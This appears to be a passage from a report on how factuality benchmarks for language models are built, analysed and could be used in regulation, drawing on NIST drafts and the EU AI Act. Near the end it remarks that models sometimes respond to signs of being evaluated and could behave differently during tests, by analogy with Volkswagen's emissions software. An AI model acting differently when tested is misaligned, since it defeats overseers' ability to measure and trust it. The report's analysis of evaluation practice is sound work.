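Running the model more times on these 1,000 questions soon gives a precise estimate of its accuracy on them (benchmark accuracy), but barely improves the estimate of its accuracy on other questions (generalized accuracy). Improving that second estimate requires more questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as did some of the models that Keller and colleagues tested.

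They ran 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They then analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, each language model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer is

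*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The analysis treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider distribution and estimates them from all 22 models' answers together. Its accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, though evaluators can partly check these against the data.

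The method also shows whether performance varies more between questions or between attempts at the same question. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about whether an argument is valid, their performance varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same one, so running the test again would change the argument scores more than the table scores.

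Generalized accuracy applies only to the pool of questions that the benchmark's questions were drawn from. The margin of error for FACTS Parametric, for example, covers only other questions that would have passed the same adversarial filter.

### The judge and the prompt

Usual margins of error also leave out the evaluator's choice of judge and prompt wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these choices. Correcting for a gap that size would turn a margin of 2.8 points into one of 6 to 9 points. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a score that would have been different with another judge or prompt. The effect is probably smaller for short factual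 answers than for long ones.

A model can get the same average score with different prompts even if its answers to individual questions change. For example, it might get 72% with each of two prompts but fail different questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined how prompt changes affect which items models get right on TruthfulQA and other hallucination benchmarks, and found severe inconsistency.

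### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures that second kind of reliability. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

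Each model answers every question six times. If it is right *c* times, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for all four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance of being right on all 16 tries. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers is 96% accurate on that family, but its score for consistency is only 33%.

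These are some of the results from November 2026, in percent:

| Model | One try | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% when an answer had to be correct on all 16 tries. Much of the drop comes from requiring every try to be correct. A model with a 97% chance on each try and unrelated mistakes would answer correctly all 16 times only 61% of the time. The top models exceed 61% because their mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it got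 right only sometimes. Repetition alone would not reveal the first group as unreliable.

Failing one question was a weak sign that a model would fail others in the same family. When a leading model made mistakes in a family, in most cases it missed only one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly succeeded on the other three. A test with one wording per question could therefore make a model appear to have or lack a skill depending on the wording chosen.

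The 86% doesn't measure how reliable leading models are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used for calibration had failed it at least once. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people answered only one question from each family, once each. They were right 90.8% of the time. Someone with that accuracy whose errors were independent would answer correctly on all 16 tries only about a fifth of the time.

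Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and only three of the 136 families test whether a model notices that something never happened or doesn't exist. The figures are therefore weak evidence about factual recall, but the method would work well for testing it. A benchmark could ask for the same date in four wordings and count the date as known only if every answer is right.

### What 445 benchmarks left out

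A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues' review is the broadest check of how often benchmark builders address this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these and left 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 and answered a set of questions about each. Some of the results are:

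| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of what they measured | 22% |
| Gave no evidence of construct validity | 47% |
| Made no comparison with tests of similar abilities | 65% |
| Made no comparison with people | 68% |
| Made no comparison with a more realistic setting | 69% |
| Used no complete real-world tasks | Over 90% |

Bean and colleagues also found that 12% of benchmarks took all their items from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of their items that way. Only 17% used any random sampling.

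These shares describe what the papers reported. A test can be valid without a published argument for its validity, or invalid despite one. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly subjective. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, including several of the best-known factuality tests.

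Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The examples in the second column apply them to factuality:

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State whether the score covers memory, documents or search |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that models don't fail because of a required answer format |
| Use representative items | Sample from the questions that people ask |
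| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare scores on the old and new versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items private |
| Compare models statistically | Publish the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Sort wrong answers by cause |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the score should matter outside the test |

They try their checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning, because that claim is broader and needs more support.

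### Evidence that a factuality test measures factuality

Psychologists have long used several kinds of evidence to judge whether a test supports a claim. One is content evidence, which concerns how well the test covers the subject of the claim. SimpleQA can support a claim about recalling single facts, and the FACTS suite can support a broader claim. But both exclude questions whose answers are likely to change soon, so neither can show that a model is accurate about current events.

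Agreement with related tests is another kind of evidence. If SimpleQA and the memory part of FACTS both measure recall, they should show similar gaps between models. They do for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which score within about a point of each other on both tests. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and similar question formats could produce the same agreement.

The four parts of FACTS should also agree to some extent if factuality is a single ability. These are the rank correlations between them, calculated from the scores of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025:

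| | Documents | Images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.54 | | |
| Memory | 0.28 | 0.54 | |
| Search | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

With only 15 models, unrelated tests could correlate at up to about 0.5 by chance. The search part stands out because its ranking has almost nothing in common with the document and image rankings.

The search part may disagree with the other parts partly because of how its questions were chosen. Cheng and colleagues filtered questions by what Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. For two of the four question types, they also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and second on documents but thirteenth and last on search. Without those two models, the search part's correlations rise to 0.54 with documents, 0.47 with memory and 0.16 with images. Some of the disagreement therefore probably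 comes from the filtering rather than from a real difference between abilities.

### What an average of four scores means

Cheng and colleagues average the four parts, with equal weights, into an overall FACTS score. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Further down, two models with nearly the same average are very different:

| | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
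|---|---|---|
| Memory | 30.6 | 51.5 |
| Search | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Documents | 62.1 | 45.6 |
| Images | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| **FACTS score** | **51.3** | **50.5** |

GPT-4.1 leads Claude by 21 points from memory and trails it by 9 with search. The order also reverses when only the questions each model attempted are counted, so the reversal is not a result of Claude declining more questions. On attempted questions, GPT-4.1 leads 53.6% to 35.5% from memory, and Claude's lead with search grows, at 88.2% to 67.1%.

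The average is the success rate for someone who draws a quarter of their requests from each part, but few people use a model that way. For someone who asks only questions like those in the memory and search parts, Claude 4.5 Opus gives more right answers than GPT-4.1 if fewer than 29% of the questions must be answered from memory, and GPT-4.1 gives more if the share is higher. The 0.8-point difference between their overall scores is also smaller than its margin of error, which is about 1.9 points if the results are treated as independent.

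As with suites of trust dimensions, the parts with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on the average. Memory scores range over 61 points and search scores over 24. If the four parts measured one ability with some error, averaging them would cancel part of that error. The weak correlations between the parts give little support for this, so the average is better understood as a summary of four different results. A buyer who knows how they will use a model should look at the part closest to that use.

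### Separating ability from model size

A valid test should also measure something different from what tests of unrelated abilities measure. This is hard to show for language models, because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on a history quiz and an algebra test can rise together across models even if knowing history doesn't help with algebra.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) identifies problems with two common ways of inferring abilities from many scores. Social scientists use factor models to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on some tests are correlated. Applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant factor that is largely a stand-in for model size. Computer scientists have adapted scaling laws, which predict performance from model size, to predict it from a summary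 of benchmark scores instead. But this summary treats all the variation in the scores as meaningful, including variation due to wrong labels or luck, and it often tracks model size too.

Kearns combines the two. In outline, his model is

ability = effect of size + other differences between models

score = effect of ability + measurement error

A large model can score well on history because of its size, because its developer trained it on better historical sources, or because of errors in the test. The analysis is meant to separate these causes.

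This approach fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, better than the factor models did, and it no longer produced the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law approach. Those predictions are stronger evidence than the fit, since a statistical model can fit known results well and still fail on new ones.

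The analysis used parts of BIG-Bench Hard, so it doesn't show whether factuality is a separate ability. It would also be hard to repeat for the models on the FACTS leaderboard, because the companies that make them seldom publish model sizes. The results still raise a doubt about the capability score in *Safetywashing*, which comes from the same kind of summary. A benchmark that correlates with that score may be measuring general ability, or it may just be another test on which large models do well.

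### Whether a missed fact was never stored

People often take a low score on a memory test to mean that a model lacks knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether the facts are missing or just hard for the model to recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, researchers give it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, usually about 100 words, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, the fact must also be recalled without that text. The model has to be right more than half the time on each of four questions, two about where Oasis first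 played and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. In the Gemma 3 family of small open models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures became more common.

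The gap between stored and known facts is partly built into the definitions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, whatever the context. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time, close to the published figures for leading models. Real results are related, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap, but they explain enough of it that one percentage can't simply be subtracted from the other.

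Other results are harder to explain this way:

- Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Among stored facts, it immediately recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited.
- GPT-5 did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text, 74% against 82.9%. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for most models, so the link between the two names was not missing.
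- Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models optimised for it had first failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

This is good evidence that many wrong answers about Wikipedia facts are failures of recall. It may not apply to obscure material outside Wikipedia, which the model may never have stored. A 40% score on a memory benchmark means that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly with the wording and amount of reasoning used in the test. The model may have stored some or all of the other answers, so a developer who assumes they are missing might pay for a larger model when better training in using stored facts would help more.

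### Error rates in real use

The evidence most users would want is that a higher score predicts fewer false statements in their own conversations. Few published studies have tested this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough comparison, because it covers both SimpleQA and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. On those prompts, a language model with web access looked for factual errors in the responses. The error rates below come from the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

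| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | Wrong claims on user prompts | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

gpt-5-thinking and o3 have nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but on user prompts, o3's share of wrong claims was nearly three times as large. o3 also had a larger share of wrong claims than gpt-5-main, even though it scores 8 points higher on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 did not come from giving much shorter answers, since it made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7.

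The comparison shows that a SimpleQA score is a poor guide to errors in a chatbot with search. It isn't a fair test of SimpleQA as a measure of memory, because the models could browse the web on the user prompts. Tests with long answers matched the results on user prompts more closely. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, a difference in the same direction as on the user prompts but larger. Four models from one company are too few to establish how well any of these tests predicts errors in use.

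The error rates are uncertain. People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked, and if most of those claims were true, a grader that approved every claim might have agreed with them more often. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that its grader tended to find more real errors than people did.

Evidence from other areas suggests that models that score well on tests often perform less well in use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four studies that found a large gap between test results and performance in use. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, such as that a patient will describe a problem clearly in one message. Researchers at Princeton University cite a growing number of field reports of a similar gap for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

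A more direct method is to replay real conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply, and counted how often the result broke OpenAI's content rules. To check the method, it replayed the conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the estimated rates with the actual ones. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as about 8 or 12.

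That check covered disallowed content. Applying it to factual errors would be harder, because a grader can often recognise a forbidden reply by reading it but has to search for evidence to tell whether a reply is true. The search would also have to reflect what was known at the time of the conversation, or an answer that was correct last month could be marked wrong today.

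## Using benchmarks in standards and regulation

People choosing a chatbot can use a benchmark score as a rough guide. A regulator who bans a product because of its score needs stronger evidence, since the company may dispute the result and ask a second laboratory to repeat the test. A benchmark with legal force therefore has to meet conditions that a leaderboard can ignore:

| Condition | Problem it prevents |
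|---|---|
| A defined quantity | One laboratory counts false claims and another counts unsupported ones |
| A fixed procedure | One prompt invites guesses and another encourages the model to abstain |
| Stated uncertainty | A product passes with 91% when a second sample of questions would have given 89% |
| Version control | The judge model changes between two tests and nobody records it |
| Independent repetition | Only the developer can run the test |
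| A reason for the pass mark | Nobody can explain why 90% is safe enough and 89% is not |

Epoch AI's new prompt for SimpleQA Verified almost stopped models from abstaining, but readers only had to avoid comparing the old and new scores. If the score had determined whether companies could sell their models, some models might have passed under one prompt and failed under the other.

### Standards for testing and standards for passing

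Some technical standards describe how to run a test, and others set the result a product must achieve. For cars, one rule can describe how a laboratory measures exhaust fumes while another sets the legal limit. If there is a standard test but no limit, buyers can compare cars, but a very dirty one can still go on sale. If there is a limit but no standard test, each manufacturer can choose the test that suits its cars.

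An AI standard can describe testing without setting a required result. The AI Standards Hub lists a technical specification that gives guidelines for evaluating the quality of AI systems but no exact metrics or thresholds, because these vary from system to system. This is sensible for a document covering many kinds of AI, but it means two developers can follow the guidelines and publish scores that aren't comparable.

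A pass mark can be relative to other models' results instead of a fixed number. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, compares how often a model breaks the benchmark's guidelines with how often several reference models do. In version 1.0, the reference models were among the best openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters. A relative mark can rise as models improve, but beating the reference models does not show that a product is safe enough for a particular use.

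### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft called NIST AI 800-2, about automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. It has three main steps:

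1. Decide what the evaluation should find out, then choose benchmarks that fit.
2. Design the test procedure, run it, keep track of the results and look for bugs.
3. Analyse the results, publish the details and limit any claims to what the evidence supports.

Validity matters from the first step. For example, a hospital should not choose a tool for summarising patient records by its SimpleQA score. At the second step, evaluators following the draft consider how well the test matches real use, its cost, and whether the results will be comparable.

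Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes some of the draft's advice on reporting, including that evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. The draft also lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. According to the draft, the statistical analysis may not account for the prompt's format. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more detail. A suitably limited claim might be that a model correctly answered 90% (plus or minus two percentage points) of 1,000 English questions without a search tool, rather than that it is "90% accurate".

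The Princeton researchers' main objection is that the draft concentrates on how often a system succeeds and gives too little attention to how predictably it does so. They tested 14 leading models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs and measured four things:

- whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults
- whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
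- how much harm its failures cause

Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their combined measure of the first three barely improved. They call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

They recommend running every task several times, and they ran each of theirs five times. Suppose two assistants both answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails on questions about children's doses, so a hospital can block those questions. The other fails on different questions each time, so the hospital can't tell which answers to check. A single run could give both the same score.

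The researchers also found that wrong reference answers distort measures of self-knowledge more than measures of accuracy. For example, an assistant that states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 95 right is perfectly calibrated. If five of its right answers are marked wrong because the reference answers are faulty, its measured accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, a small relative change, but its measured overconfidence rises from zero to five points. A regulator who set a limit on overconfidence would therefore need very accurate reference answers.

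Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups commented on the draft's scope in the National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried the guidance on language models that recommend homes to buyers and concluded that the most important decisions come in the first step, because a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody chose to test for it. For example, an assistant that described every house accurately would get full marks on a factuality benchmark, even if it directed Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods.

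The groups want evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare to test for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes, and to continue after a product goes on sale. They also ask for advice on what to do when an evaluation shows harm. Their case for testing discrimination separately is strong, but the guidance is voluntary, so some of their requests, such as mandatory monitoring, would need a law or contract to enforce them.

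NFHA's trial also exposed two problems with automatic grading. Manual checks found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automatic scores had missed. The company providing the judge model could also withdraw it at any time, which would stop the evaluation from working. If a law relied on such a test, evaluators would therefore need a replacement judge whose grades they had already compared with the first judge's.

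Comments closed on March 31, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### The July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published a best-practice document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on the NIST draft but is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It adds detail on several of the conditions for a legal standard, especially a fixed procedure and version control.

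Evaluators should number test versions in a way that distinguishes major redesigns from bug fixes. They should also record the model version, the company that ran it, the prompts, the settings and the exact code. Two companies can offer the same model in different forms, for example with different limits on input length. Evaluators should keep the automated judge's records as well as the model's, and compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

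The document distinguishes between prompts and grading. The grading rules should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. A regulator would usually want to know how a product performs as sold, so it should test the product with the company's own instructions and settings.

If evaluators adjust the prompts, they should use separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the document suggests two to five questions for trying things out, 70% to 80% of the total for adjusting the test and 20% to 30% for the score, though it says that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. With 1,000 questions, that could leave 250 for the score. For a model that is 90% accurate, the margin of error would then be 3.7 points, compared with 1.9 if all 1,000 were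 scored. A regulator could avoid this increase by supplying a separate set of practice questions.

The guidance does not cover how to build new benchmarks or interpret results, so it does not help an evaluator decide whether a score of 90%, for example, is good enough.

### Tests on data that developers never see

NIST also started its own testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations give NIST unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models without releasing the data. This makes contamination less likely and means that someone other than the developer runs the test.

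NIST's road map for the programme (NIST, 2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. The public results will include the task, the metric and measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tests are for models that analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None tests factual recall, although language processing is a possible later theme.

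AITE has no pass mark. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on AITE's tasks may not carry over to new data, and that a NIST report is not an endorsement. A company therefore can't use its AITE results as a safety certificate. The programme is more useful as a model for how a public body could run a private test than as a source of evidence about chatbots.

### The accuracy requirement in the EU AI Act

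Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their working life. In the instructions for use, the developer has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article does not name a benchmark or set a minimum score.

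The requirement covers high-risk systems rather than language models as such. One model could power a tool that ranks job applicants and an app that suggests recipes, and only the first would normally be high-risk. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

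The EU amended the Act in 2026 to set these later dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Garrigues notes that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the original August 2 deadline. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can also limit how far the Act applies to a product if the product's own safety law has similar requirements for AI.

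The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely open. Compliance should take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance. Two companies selling tools that extract work histories from job applications could therefore set different thresholds, one requiring 85% of the extracted facts to be right and the other 97%. The Act gives no number for judging which threshold is appropriate.

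This flexibility makes sense because an error rate that is tolerable in a list of suggested job titles would be dangerous in a list of drug doses. However, an authority that wanted to challenge the 85% tool would have to argue about the threshold case by case. Comparing the tool with the state of the art would not always settle the matter. If the best available system were right only 60% of the time, matching it would not make a product suitable for deciding who gets an interview.

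Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and a voluntary code of practice helps them comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. This requirement covers the quality of the tests but not how accurate a model must be.

### European and international standards

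The EU expects harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, to fill in much of the detail of the AI Act's requirements. A system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the Commission, public authorities then have to prove otherwise. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, and checks each finished standard against the Act before listing it.

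Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, received the request in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up their work on the standards, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed documents. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for finishing the work.

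Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so following it does not show that a system is accurate. On October 21, European Parliament Research described all the other standards as still under development.

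These are the documents most relevant to testing language models:

| Document | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems in general | European draft |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Measuring the accuracy of language systems | Draft; German consultation closed November 4, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that takes and produces text | Early draft |
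| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Overview of benchmarking for AI quality | In the process of publication in early 2026 |

The first matches Article 15 most closely. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terms, requirements and guidance for every sector, so it is unlikely to contain a pass mark specific to medical chatbots.

ISO/IEC 23282 comes from the two main international standards bodies, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, also lists it as a draft European standard. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, the standard covers how to choose, carry out and interpret evaluation methods, and sets requirements for how evaluators apply the metrics. It could therefore help two laboratories calculate the same metric in the same way, but someone else would have to decide what result is acceptable.

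Singapore proposed the third document. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. According to ISO, it will build on ISO/IEC 23282 and cover red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and how to interpret and document results.

Outsiders have limited means of checking this work. The German edition of the ISO/IEC 23282 draft costs at least €229.30, while most of the benchmark papers researchers rely on are free. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 27, 2026), the European Ombudsman asks the Commission to make the process more transparent. Transparency matters because a committee's choice of metric could decide which products the law presumes to be accurate.

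### What a 90% rule would have to specify

Imagine a draft rule that says: "A medical assistant must have a factual accuracy of at least 90%." Two competent laboratories could test the same assistant and disagree for any of these reasons:

| Left open by the rule | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions to ask | One in ten is about a rare disease: 93.4% | Half are about rare diseases: 83% |
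| What to count | Single claims: 98% | Whole answers of ten claims: 82% |
| How to treat abstentions | Leaves them out: 95.7% | Counts them as failures: 88% |
| How to grade | Accepts every right answer: 92% | Rejects 4% of right answers: 88.3% |
| How to check reference answers | All are correct: 92% | 3% are wrong: 89.2% |

Each row is a separate example in which the assistant passes in the first laboratory and fails in the second. In the first row, it correctly answers 96% of questions about common conditions and 70% of those about rare diseases. In the second, each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. In the third, it gets 880 of 1,000 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 80. In the last two, its true accuracy is 92%, the grader accepts no wrong answers, and the assistant's answers never match an incorrect reference answer.

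Before the laboratories could expect to agree, the rule would have to specify at least the following:

1. The product under test, including the model version, the company's instructions and any search tool. It should also say which updates require a new test.
2. The people whose questions the test represents, such as patients or doctors, and how to draw a random sample of those questions. The languages and the share of questions about each subject need fixing as well.
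3. The source and date of the reference answers, because medical advice changes and differs between countries. Two doctors could answer each question separately, with a third settling disagreements, and an audit of a random sample could estimate how many errors remain.
4. The unit of the score, and whether an answer that omits a vital warning counts as correct.
5. The grader, its exact instructions and the lowest acceptable agreement with doctors, measured separately for right and wrong answers.
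6. The treatment of abstentions.
7. The number of questions, the number of runs and how the margin of error affects the result.

The sixth item can determine whether a rule protects patients or harms them. Suppose abstentions count as failures, so the assistant with 880 right answers scores 88% and fails. Its developer then trains it to guess at the 80 questions it used to decline, and 30% of the guesses are right. The assistant now passes with 904 right answers (90.4%), but its wrong answers have risen from 40 to 96.

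Leaving out abstentions creates the opposite problem, since an assistant could pass by answering only the easiest questions. A better rule would set two limits, for example wrong answers to no more than 5% of all questions and right answers to at least 80%. The original assistant would pass and the one that guesses would fail. The exact limits would still need justification.

The laboratories can also reach different verdicts by chance. If the assistant's true accuracy is 91% and each laboratory draws its own 1,000 questions, each has about a 12% chance of measuring less than 90%. Their verdicts would then differ about 22% of the time, even if they agreed on everything else.

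A regulator could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 90%. The assistant would then need 918 right answers out of 1,000 (91.8%), or 233 out of 250 (93.2%). Poor products would be less likely to pass by luck, but more good ones would fail. Whether to set this requirement depends on which mistake is worse, so the decision can't be left to the laboratories.

A single accuracy figure also treats all errors alike. Stating the wrong year for a drug's approval is much less harmful than stating ten times the right dose, so the rule would need a separate limit for dangerous errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a laboratory would need to test the model on about 3,000 randomly chosen questions and find no dangerous answers.

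Finally, whoever sets the pass mark at 90% has to explain why. The Princeton University researchers suggest that 90% might be enough for a system that assists a person but not for one that works alone. Suppose an AI assistant answers patients' questions and is wrong 10% of the time. If it writes to patients directly, 10% of the answers they receive are wrong. If a doctor reads every draft and catches four-fifths of the errors, that falls to 2%. The true figure may be higher than 2%, because doctors might check less carefully once they trust the assistant.

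### Pass marks, disclosure and tests as targets

A regulator could require companies to publish their results instead of setting a pass mark. A hospital and a medical school could then look for different strengths, and regulators would not have to agree on one pass mark for both. But disclosure works poorly without a standard test. The developer of the assistant in the example could truthfully advertise 95.7% and leave out that it had declined 80 questions.

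Disclosure also assumes that buyers can understand the results and act on them. A hospital may have staff who can do this, but a parent using a chatbot probably won't read an accuracy table. The case for a minimum benchmark score is strongest when users can't judge the product themselves and a mistake could seriously hurt them.

Fixed minimum scores quickly become outdated. A minimum accuracy of 40% on *AA-Omniscience* would have excluded every model in November 2025, but a year later the best model scored nearly twice that on the revised questions. A minimum based on the best current models can soon become too easy to meet. If the minimum is based on how much harm is acceptable, models may not meet it for years, and the right decision may be to keep the product off the market.

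A legally required test also gives developers a strong reason to train for it, because failing would stop sales, whereas a low place on a leaderboard is just bad publicity. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of questions in the style of the official test. Its official score rises from 86% to 93%, but its accuracy on patients' own questions rises only from 86% to 87%. The product would go from failing to passing even though its answers to patients had barely improved.

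In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could also behave differently during a test, even if nobody intended it to, because models sometimes respond to signs that they are being evaluated.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), another NIST draft, addresses the problem of tests as targets. It describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals. It has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and it recommends combining several kinds of evaluation with tests in real use (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*). Marks, a risk consultant, advises companies to ask what an evaluation proved and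 what it left out, instead of only whether the system passed.

When each organisation designs its own assessment, it is harder for developers to train their models for the test, but the results are also harder to compare, and a company could design an easy assessment. This approach suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product will work. A regulator comparing many products needs a common procedure, so it has to limit training for the test in other ways.

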